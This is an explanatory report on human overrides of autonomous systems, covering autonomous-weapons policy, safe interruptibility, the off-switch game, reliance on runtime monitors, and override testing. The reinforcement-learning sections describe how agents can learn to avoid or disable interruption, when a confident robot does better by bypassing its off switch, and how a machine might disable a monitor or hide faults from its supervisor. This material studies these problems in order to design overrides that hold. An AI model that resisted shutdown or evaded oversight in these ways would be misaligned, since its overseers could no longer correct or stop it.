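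On 5 June, President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary) until 3 September to issue it and required a review every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the directive's 2023 wording may no longer be current.

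The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command but does not specify how much human judgement an attack needs. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which a supervisor on the loop could satisfy. It also aims to speed up AI adoption. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC considers the memorandum's promises about constitutional rights and civil liberties lip service.

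Congress may put stricter rules into law. The annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require autonomous weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators, with adequate monitoring data
- a way to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

It would also turn the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and wants the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

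The bill includes parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that he wants to ensure humans keep authority over lethal force. The bill's firmest provision would ban autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

It would also create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If that record included the attacks that operators stopped, it would provide some of the missing evidence on how often human vetoes work.

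None of this was law by early October. On 22 July the House passed its own bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had failed to open debate on its version eight days earlier.

On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

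### What the UN talks decided

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The members decide by consensus, so one government can block a new rule.

Much of the debate has been about "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Some people take it to mean that a person approves every target, while others think it is enough that a person can stop the weapon. The American delegation has preferred to speak of appropriate levels of human judgement.

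The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact definition of meaningful human control in 2018. They require that the system respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and that at least one of those people understand both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. A stop button alone doesn't meet this standard, because the person holding it may not understand how the weapon picks its targets, and the weapon may not respond to the reasons that person considers important.

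A group of government experts negotiated a draft in September 2026. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a report by The Washington Post, describes what the American and Russian delegations persuaded the group to take out:

- a requirement that a person verify a target identified by AI before a strike
- requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably"
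- a provision on the ethical aspects of using AI in combat

UNN's headline is overstated, because the text was only a draft and no existing rule changed. Attackers still have to do everything feasible to verify their targets. But a specific requirement for human verification would have been much harder to avoid through interpretation. It might also have ruled out automatic fire at incoming missiles, depending on whether a person could verify a type of target in advance. Predictability matters for overrides too, because supervisors need to anticipate what a weapon will do in order to judge whether to stop it.

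The experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement but left its legal status open, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). That question went to the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters.

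The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding agreement. In October, 163 states had supported such negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

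Those states could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter, but it might not bind the countries that make many of the weapons.

### Who is responsible for an unused veto?

Supporters of operator-supervised weapons argue that these weapons can respond to fast modern attacks while keeping humans responsible. Even if a crew has no time to approve each shot, its commander had time to decide whether to switch on automatic mode, and an operator can still stop the firing. In their view, the commander is responsible for the decision to use the weapon, much as for any other order.

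Lack of time is a convincing reason to let a weapon fire without approval when it defends a ship against missiles, because the ship could be lost during the wait. It is less convincing for a drone that searches a road for lorries, because the drone can often circle while a person checks the target. Its designers therefore need some other reason to let it fire without approval.

The supporters' claim about responsibility also has a gap. Commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take feasible steps. This rule does not extend to a weapon's actions, because a weapon has no criminal intent and so cannot commit a crime. A commander who recklessly sends one into a crowded town may be personally guilty of an unlawful attack. But if everybody took reasonable care and the software still misidentified a bus as a troop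 carrier, there may be no crime.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if weapons were sufficiently autonomous, nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they caused. The state would still be responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces, and might owe compensation. That may not satisfy people who think an individual should answer for the deaths.

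Critics of overrides worry that blame will shift to the person nearest the stop button. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Patriot officer whom an army board wanted to reprimand over the F/A-18 shootdown may be an example.

It is fair to blame operators for not using a veto only if they had the information, authority and time to use it. Suppose one operator supervises twenty drones, each of which alerts the operator 30 seconds before it attacks. If checking an attack takes 10 seconds, the operator can check three that are announced at once, but if eight are, five go ahead unchecked.

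The operator isn't negligent for failing to stop one of those five attacks. Somebody else assigned twenty drones to one person and decided that an attack should proceed if nobody had checked it. If the drones had needed the operator's consent, the five attacks would have waited, and the result would have been missed targets rather than unexamined strikes. Investigators should therefore start with whoever chose the staffing and the default.

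Criminal courts would probably protect this operator, because people are generally liable for failing to act only if they could have acted. The operator would have less protection from military discipline and public opinion. A log of what was on the operator's screen, and for how long, would make it harder to shift the blame onto the operator. The target-selection records described in the Senate bill would provide part of that evidence.

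### Limits set before launch

Others place human control mainly in the decisions made before launch, such as what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. The limits set then still apply when the link fails or the attack is too fast for anyone to stop, as long as the weapon can still measure its position and the time.

A simple calculation shows how much they matter. If civilian vehicles enter an area at a steady rate, the number a weapon will encounter is:

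**civilian vehicles encountered = arrivals per km² per hour × area × time**

Suppose two arrive per square kilometre every hour, and the weapon mistakes one in 1,000 for a military vehicle:

| Limits | Civilian vehicles encountered | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km² for 10 minutes | 0.33 | 0.0003 |
| 10 km² for 1 hour | 20 | 0.02 |
| 50 km² for 6 hours | 600 | 0.6 |

The widest limits lead to 1,800 times as many expected mistakes as the tightest. By comparison, a supervisor who caught nine mistakes in ten would reduce them tenfold. But under tight limits, the weapon will also encounter fewer enemy vehicles.

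Limits are based on what people knew at launch. If a family shelters in a barn that was empty when the commander approved the area, the limits won't protect them, but a supervisor with a good view might. Limits can also be so wide that they hardly restrict anything. Directive 3000.09 requires them to be consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions but sets no maximum, so a commander who intends a six-hour search over 50 km² could meet that requirement.

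The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. It has recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale, together with human supervision and a timely way to intervene. Combining limits with supervision makes sense because a supervisor is most useful for problems that nobody foresaw at launch, and tight limits reduce the number of those problems.

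### A weapon that can refuse

Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson went further, landing between US soldiers and villagers and helping to rescue some of the villagers. A commander with obedient machines would not face such resistance.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from firing if an attack broke the rules its designers had given it. Such software can also block lawful attacks by mistake. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 ordered attacks are unlawful, and the software blocks 90% of those but also 1% of the lawful ones. It would block 9 unlawful attacks and about 100 lawful ones, so more than 90% of the attacks it blocked would be lawful.

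Some of the wrong refusals would get people killed, for instance when an air-defence battery does not fire at a real missile. An enemy who learned the software's rules could also protect an ammunition lorry by putting a red cross on it.

Letting an operator overrule a refusal solves those problems but brings back the original one, because an officer who gave an unlawful order could overrule the weapon's refusal to carry it out. A designer could require a second officer, outside the first one's command, to confirm the order. That could work for an attack planned hours ahead, but an incoming missile would leave too little time.

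Whether people can override a weapon also depends on which orders it can refuse. If it can refuse an order to stop, they have no override, even if the refusal is justified. Designers can let the weapon refuse orders to fire but not orders to stop, so that either the weapon or its supervisor can prevent an attack.

Whoever writes the refusal rules gains power over the force that uses the weapon. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block or disable a military AI system that American personnel depend on. A manufacturer that secretly added its own refusal rule would violate that policy. A rule that the department specified and tested would be easier to reconcile with the policy, but the senior officials who might give an unlawful order could also have the rule removed. Requiring outside approval for any change would make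 the rule harder to remove.

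## What changes when the overridden unit learns?

A unit that learns from experience also learns from its overrides. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train robots, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that reward. An override affects what the agent learns by changing its actions and rewards. The agent may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it, or to prevent them from stopping it. It may also learn to take risks because the override always stops it in time.

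### The robot that stays indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside, the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time each job takes, fetching earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

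Nobody intended this: the designers set the right rewards, and the person only wanted to keep the robot dry. Orseau and Armstrong say that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data would probably introduce its own bias. The problem can spread in a fleet because agents may also learn from each other's interruptions, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

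### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in the world around it. While the interruption lasts, a substitute policy, such as "stop moving", replaces the robot's usual policy (its rule for choosing actions). The probability that the robot takes action *a* is then:

**θ × I × (probability under the substitute) + (1 − θ × I) × (probability under its own policy)**

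I is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption, such as when somebody has pressed the stop button, and 0 if it doesn't. It can also take values in between. θ is the chance that the interruption then takes effect. If θ is 0.9, the robot stops for about nine presses out of ten.

An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the best policy for a world without interruptions. This has to hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any substitute policy, with θ rising towards 1 on some suitable schedule. In effect, the agent acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. A safely interruptible warehouse robot would keep going outside to fetch boxes, even if people repeatedly carried it in from the rain.

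### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both estimate the value of each action in each situation, and after every step they move the estimate towards a target:

**Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action**

**Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken**

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Orseau and Armstrong set it to 0.5 in an abstract example, which can be restated with a robot that can stay at a bench or go into an aisle. The robot earns 0.9 per step at the bench, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. It earns 1 per step in the aisle, including the step into it, for a discounted total of 2, so it should choose the aisle.

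Now a supervisor halts the robot half the time just after it enters the aisle. A halted step earns nothing, so even if no more halts follow, being halted is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, while carrying on is worth 2. The two algorithms then value the step into the aisle differently:

| After the robot enters the aisle | Q-learning target | Sarsa target |
|---|---|---|
| It carries on | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
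| The supervisor halts it | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Average | 2 | 1.75 |

The Q-learning robot keeps entering the aisle, but the Sarsa robot learns that the aisle is worth less than the bench and stays at the bench to avoid the supervisor. "Safe Sarsa" fixes this with a small change to the target, which uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the supervisor forced on it.

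Q-learning passes only if the robot records the halt as an action. If the warehouse robot instead records a shutdown in the rain as a result of fetching boxes, Q-learning will also estimate that fetching earns 0.5 and keep the robot indoors.

### What the proof requires

The proof for these two algorithms assumes that the reward is correct, that there is a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Even then, it guarantees only what the agent learns in the long run, so a robot halfway through training may still avoid the aisle.

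Because the robot needs to try everything, the override must be designed to fail sometimes. If it always stopped the robot at the same point, the robot would never find out what happens beyond it. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the robot ignores a press of the button with probability *c* / log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, it would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. Setting *c* to 0.01 reduces that to 0.07%, but the robot then explores the interrupted situations much more slowly.

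Ignoring an override press does no harm in a simulation but would be unacceptable next to a factory worker. If the robot doesn't have to keep learning in service, engineers can finish the training and then add an override that always works.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in a much wider range of environments, but that no real computer could run. This is evidence that a capable agent need not resist interruption. They left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust the policy directly, which engineers now often use to train robots.

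Designers don't always want safe interruptibility. A robot shouldn't learn from interruptions caused by rain, but if people keep stopping it at the edge of a loading dock, it should learn to stay away from the edge.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask whether an agent that plans ahead would leave its off switch working. An agent that is certain of its goal can't achieve it once switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch unless the person controlling the switch never makes mistakes. In their game, the robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act without consulting the person, propose the action and let the person decide, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

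Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A perfect supervisor would allow the action only if it was good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the supervisor chooses wrongly 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still the best option.

A robot that is more confident in its action has less reason to defer:

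| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect supervisor | Deferring to one who errs 20% of the time | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |

A robot never does worse by deferring to a perfect supervisor than by acting on its own, however confident it is. But the more reliable the robot becomes, the fewer mistakes its supervisor can make before the robot does better by bypassing the off switch. Sometimes that is the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

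The type of mistake the supervisor makes also matters. At 95%, the erring supervisor loses 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.9 by stopping good actions and only 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.2 by allowing bad ones. If the supervisor still allowed 20% of bad actions but stopped only 2% of good ones, deferring would be worth 9.1, more than the 8.5 from acting. Avoiding needless overrides therefore gives a reliable machine less reason to evade the necessary ones.

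In the game, waiting for an answer also does not reduce the value of the outcome. If it reduced that value by 1, even a perfect supervisor would add nothing at 95%.

### Which assumptions critics reject

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the robot already tries to do what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such an agent is a difficult unsolved problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the result weakens if the agent is overconfident or the person's interventions are irrational. It conjectures that most agents will treat their goals as settled, in which case the argument for deferring doesn't apply. It also acknowledges the rival view that training can reward deference directly.

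The person must also be the robot's only source of information about what is best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that information only the agent has can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. This might apply to a drone that has seen something its operator can't see.

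Designers could make the robot less certain about what people want, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the agent a small set of safety goals, including keeping the off switch working, so the agent doesn't need this uncertainty.

These objections show that the game can't guarantee a working off switch, even though they don't refute its arithmetic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that a sufficiently capable AI agent may resist or circumvent shutdown. It recommends override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with.

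### Learning to lean on the override

An agent can also come to depend on its override. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation, many of them with a runtime-assurance monitor switched on. They then tested the agents with the monitor on and off, and counted an agent as dependent if it did much worse with the monitor off.

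Some agents became dependent and others didn't, even with identical settings apart from the random numbers used in training. In the results below, all the agents used the learning algorithm PPO and a Simplex monitor that predicted whether the backup controller could still recover:

| Docking task | Penalty for each intervention in training | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
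| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, agents trained in these two ways succeeded every time, with or without the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that penalizing interventions makes agents less likely to depend on the monitor, though agents in the two-dimensional task still did much worse without it.

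Agents can succeed about as often without a monitor and still depend on it for safety. With a monitor that used a safety boundary calculated in advance, unpenalised agents docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the monitor on and 83% with it off. But the monitor intervened in about 242 of every 349 steps, and without it the agents broke the speed limits in 155 of 230. Penalised agents broke them in about 1 step of 703. Agents trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty also broke the limits in half their steps, so the monitor had kept the unpenalised agents safe, but they had not learned the limits.

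In another arrangement, the training data recorded the monitor's action as if the agent had chosen it. PPO agents trained this way kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the monitor on, but for only 65 on average with it off. Agents using another algorithm, SAC, kept it upright for all 200 either way. This fits Orseau and Armstrong's distinction, since PPO, like Sarsa, learns from the policy it is following, while SAC, like Q-learning, can learn from other behaviour. However, the pattern comes from only one simple task, and results from the two-dimensional docking task can't confirm it because the SAC agents almost never managed to dock.

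Penalizing an agent for interventions encourages it to avoid them by any means it has. A machine that could disable its monitor or hide a fault from its supervisor could therefore avoid penalties without operating safely. These simulations couldn't reveal this drawback because a simulated spacecraft can avoid interventions only by flying safely.

Dependence also undermines the safety calculation for an emergency override. Suppose a monitor fails to act once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the unit needs the monitor once in 1,000 hours, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours. If the unit has learned to rely on the monitor ten times an hour, that rises to about once in 1,000 hours.

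### Keep the filter or train it away

Recent robot research takes two approaches to this problem. One is to train a policy that stays safe after engineers remove the override. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this with a Unitree G1 humanoid in *CBF-RL*. In simulation, a safety filter corrected the robot's unsafe actions, and an extra reward encouraged it to propose safe ones. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. Yang and colleagues warn that a policy trained with a filter alone may never learn the safety limits.

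*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) shows how dangerous it can be to remove a safety filter. In a test with three agents and four obstacles, policies trained with one algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed, compared with 8% for another algorithm. With 16 agents, policies from both algorithms collided in every episode because their training data contained no crowded near-collisions. Distillation, which trains the policy to make the filter's corrections itself, eliminated collisions in the three-agent test. With 16 agents, it reduced them to between 2% and 13% of episodes, which is still far too many for a robot with no other protection.

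The other approach is to keep the filter permanently and train the policy to work with it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train and operate with the same filter, so they learn strategies that avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) found that a policy trained without the filter it would later use earned less reward and was slightly less safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that training under a suitable filter need not reduce the policy's eventual performance.

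Keeping the filter makes more sense when engineers can verify it but the policy is too complicated to check. The policy can then depend on the filter as long as the unit never operates without it, but a filter fault has to be treated as an emergency itself.

### When control returns

Even a unit that has finished learning can react badly to an override if it relies on memory. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied a simulated drone that remembered past observations because its sensors didn't always show all the nearby traffic. During an override, its memory kept updating while somebody else chose the manoeuvres. When the drone regained control, the altered memory changed its actions, which changed its flight path and then its memory again, and this raised its risk of collision.

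Conrad and colleagues redesigned the memory to account for interruptions. The best version reduced collisions after an override by 74% compared with the standard design, and the drone flew just as well when nobody interrupted it. The simulation had only one drone flying at constant speed and height, so the figure may not carry over to real aircraft. But the problem is easy to miss, because a rule like the delivery robot's returns control once the unit is back in a safe position, without any check that its memory is still reliable.

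## How is an override tested before anyone relies on it?

Before an override goes into service, somebody has to decide whether the evidence that it works is good enough. Engineers present that evidence in an assurance case, made up of a claim, an argument for it, and the evidence behind the argument. The claim has to specify where and how people will use the system, because an override that is safe in a fenced factory cell may be dangerous in a street.

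"This override makes the aircraft safer" is too broad to test, but engineers can split it into four narrower claims:

| Claim | What would disprove it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| It fires when needed | Missed emergencies | Steer the unit into danger, in simulation or with a safety margin |
| It stays quiet otherwise | Nuisance activations | Fly or replay ordinary operations |
| It works once it has fired | Accidents after an activation | Start the recovery from many different states |
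| Its own faults create no new danger | Harm in a situation that was safe before | Feed it bad data and break its parts |

Each claim needs its own test, since an override that fired constantly would never miss an emergency but would also fire when there was none. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner shows what can happen if the last claim is false. Its software had a function that pushed the nose down to protect against a stall. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the function reacted to false readings from a single sensor, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) conclude from the MAX, in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, that developers have to show that an override prevents collisions and also look for collisions it would cause.

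An assurance case can fail if its writers look only for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

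### Sixty thousand simulated dives

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three claims in unusual detail. The University of Tulsa study, done for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, tested NASA software that does for light aircraft what Auto GCAS does for fighters. The tests used a model of the Cessna 172, a popular four-seat aircraft. The fighter system has one escape manoeuvre, but this software chooses among three: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It waits until only one of them would still work, then flies that one.

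Each simulated run went as follows:

1. The computer picked a random position, speed, bank angle and wind over 2,500 square miles of southern California, part of it flat and part mountainous.
2. It discarded any starting state in which the override would have fired immediately.
3. One autopilot deliberately flew the aircraft towards the ground.
4. The override checked the predicted escape paths once a second. When the last usable path came within 50 feet of the terrain, a second autopilot took over and flew it.
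5. The researchers compared the aircraft's actual path with a more detailed terrain map to see whether it had hit the ground.

The override fired in 49,804 of the 64,493 runs, and the aircraft still hit the ground in 771 of those. The study's headline protection rate is therefore 98.45%. The aircraft crashed in one of the runs where the override didn't fire, but the researchers excluded that crash because the aircraft had started too close to the ground.

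| Escape manoeuvre | Times used | Avoided the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing left turn | 7,337 | 96.61% |
| Straight climb | 598 | 97.65% |
| Climbing right turn | 41,869 | 98.78% |

Left turns failed nearly three times as often as right turns. A likely cause is that the software predicted the aircraft's path less accurately in left turns, as it did in a separate set of 645 trials. The crashes clustered in the mountains, and many happened near stalling speed, when the aircraft can barely climb or turn away.

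With so many runs, chance alone would move the 98.45% by only about 0.1 percentage points. The simulation's simplifications matter more. Every simulated aircraft carried one 180-pound pilot and the same amount of fuel, although the 645 trials had shown that the software's predictions were worse for heavy or lopsided loads. A run also counted as a success if the aircraft cleared the ground by a single foot, although a real aircraft flying that low might hit a tree.

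The percentage also depends on the starting states, which the researchers chose for convenience rather than from accident records. Testing over more mountainous terrain would probably have lowered the percentage even with the same override. The study's simulation chapter shares its title, *Evaluating a Ground Collision Avoidance System Using Simulation Based Techniques*, with a repository entry that contains only a withdrawal notice. The notice includes no reason, so it is not evidence of an error.

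### Replaying ordinary flights

Hook and colleagues tested whether the override activates unnecessarily by running recordings of real flights through it. Most aircraft in the United States broadcast their position, altitude and speed, ideally once a second, and anyone with a suitable receiver can record the signals. The researchers used recordings of Cessna 172s near Van Nuys Airport in Los Angeles from January to April 2021. They calculated missing details such as the bank angle, then checked where the override would have activated. None of the flights ended in a collision, so most activations would have been unnecessary.

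The recordings covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours. The override would have fired 6,757 times, or about twice an hour, and at least once in 34.05% of the segments.

Most of these activations were near runways, because landing requires a pilot to fly towards the ground. The software already stayed silent inside a rectangle around each runway in its database. The researchers measured the effect by running one month's flights both ways:

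| March 2021 | Runway suppression off | Runway suppression on |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with no activation | 40% | 66% |
| Total activations | 3,482 | 1,819 |

Many of the remaining activations happened just outside the rectangles, as aircraft lined up to land. Hook and colleagues suggest silencing the override within a set distance of any runway instead. That would prevent many nuisance activations, but it would also remove the protection for a pilot about to hit a hill on the approach.

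Training flights set off the override most often. Student pilots practise touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway or flies low over it, climbs away and circles back. One student could trigger the override at the same point on every circuit. A sudden automatic climb or turn so close to the ground could itself cause an accident.

It is safer to read the 34% figure as the share of segments with any activation, whether or not it was required. The study's summary describes all these activations as unrequired, but according to its own analysis, several were warranted on a flight where the pilot was practising emergency landings.

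Errors in the recordings inflated the number as well. Some positions placed a landing aircraft beside the runway, outside the silent rectangle. In fewer than 1% of cases, the recorded altitude dropped almost to zero within seconds. The calculations also ignored wind. In a replay, the aircraft continues along its recorded path after each activation. A real override would have changed the path, and an annoyed pilot might have switched the override off. The sample covers only one type of aircraft, near one airport, over four months.

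Even so, the replay and the simulation both support the conclusion that the designers could probably delay activation, with slightly less protection but far fewer nuisance activations. In most simulated rescues the aircraft cleared the ground by more than the 50 feet the software aims for, which suggests that it activates earlier than necessary.

Blackbird Aerospace had better results when it flew a version of the same NASA software on a real light aircraft. In their report for the company, LeClair and colleagues describe nuisance activations as low over 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, including low flying and airport approaches. At the replay's rate, there would have been about 120. The software version, the better sensor data and the type of flying could each explain part of the difference. The flights also revealed critical deficiencies in the software.

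### Diving at mountains

The fighter system went through much longer flight testing. By 2009, according to Skoog, an experimental F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years of development, and more than 40 pilots had evaluated the system. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports more than 2,000 further recoveries in a 2010 project, after which engineers adjusted the path predictions, the recoveries and the height margins. These counts of recoveries flown don't give a success rate.

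A 1998 American-Swedish campaign tested an override that stops an aircraft from flying into the ground. Over 29 flights and more than 350 manoeuvres, testers gave the computer an imaginary floor above the real ground. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a passenger's account on an F-16 enthusiast website, describes a dive that simulated an unconscious pilot, with the floor set at 6,000 feet. The override activated when the aircraft was pointing 55 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft levelled out 280 feet above the floor. If the override had failed, the space below the floor would have given the pilot time to pull up.

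Engineers on the ground monitored the aircraft's speed, dive angle and bank angle by radio and called off a run if any of them left the planned range. They called off the first attempt at the unconscious-pilot dive because the aircraft was too fast. The pilots also checked for nuisance activations by flying about 200 feet above the ground at more than 520 knots, over power lines and between hills. The override did not activate during that run.

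For the later tests, Skoog's team simulated every run before flying it. The first flights left the pilot at least 4 seconds to react if the override failed. The team then reduced this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. According to LeClair and colleagues, US Air Force testers treat anything below 2.5 seconds as high risk, and below 1.5 seconds they require an automatic recovery system that is already well tested and trusted.

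Flight tests are most dangerous in the situations where the override is supposed to act. Skoog's team also used the flights to check its simulation, especially in conditions where they knew the simulation was poor, so they could rely on it for runs too dangerous to fly.

### Breaking it on purpose

In fault injection, testers deliberately introduce errors to see how the override responds. They might freeze the altitude reading, shift the terrain map sideways, delay a message or crash one of the computers. The override passes if it still works, or if it detects the fault, disengages and warns the crew. It fails if it takes control and makes a safe situation dangerous. The bad altitudes in the Tulsa recordings were an accidental test of this kind, and the software responded to some of them by calling for a recovery.

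Fault injection requires an override that keeps running while the unit fails. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone flight tests in which the monitoring software ran independently of an autopilot that had no safety assurance. Either the monitoring software or the pilot could start the emergency response. Because the two systems are separate, testers can disable the autopilot without disabling its monitor.

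Some faults are hard to find because an override that has silently failed looks the same as one that has had nothing to do. Regular checks limit how long such a fault can last. On average, a hidden fault exists for half the interval between checks before somebody finds it:

**share of time out of action ≈ fault rate × interval between checks / 2**

If an override develops a hidden fault once in 10,000 hours and a technician checks it every 1,000 hours, the override will not work about 5% of the time. Checking every 100 hours reduces that to 0.5%.

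Link-loss drills apply the same idea to communications. The humanoid robot stopped safely all 12 times its team cut the connection, but a fuller drill would also vary when and how the link fails. The link might fail while the robot is turning, drop some messages, or reconnect and deliver an outdated command.

### Trials with people who don't know what is coming

If a person supervises the system, the test has to include that person, and the failure has to come at a time they don't expect. People respond faster after practice, so only the first unexpected failure gives a realistic result. The test also needs long uneventful periods before the failure, and other work that competes for the supervisor's attention.

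These requirements conflict with the need for many trials. A crew that faced sixty false alarms in one afternoon would come to expect them. Testers would learn far more from sixty crews that each faced one during an otherwise normal week, but this would cost much more. The tests should also include genuine emergencies, since a crew that rejected every alarm would get a perfect score on false alarms.

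Airports give security screeners surprise tests during real work. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray scan of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener it was fake once they have responded. This immediate feedback partly answers Bainbridge's objection that operators would lose trust in a system that faked failures. But adding false missiles to the screen of an air-defence battery that was ready to fire would be much too dangerous.

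### How often may it fail?

LeClair and colleagues propose failure limits for automatic ground-collision systems on small single-engine aircraft. They adapted most of the numbers from the rules for TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The FAA commissioned the report, but the limits are not FAA policy.

| Type of failure | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation while cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
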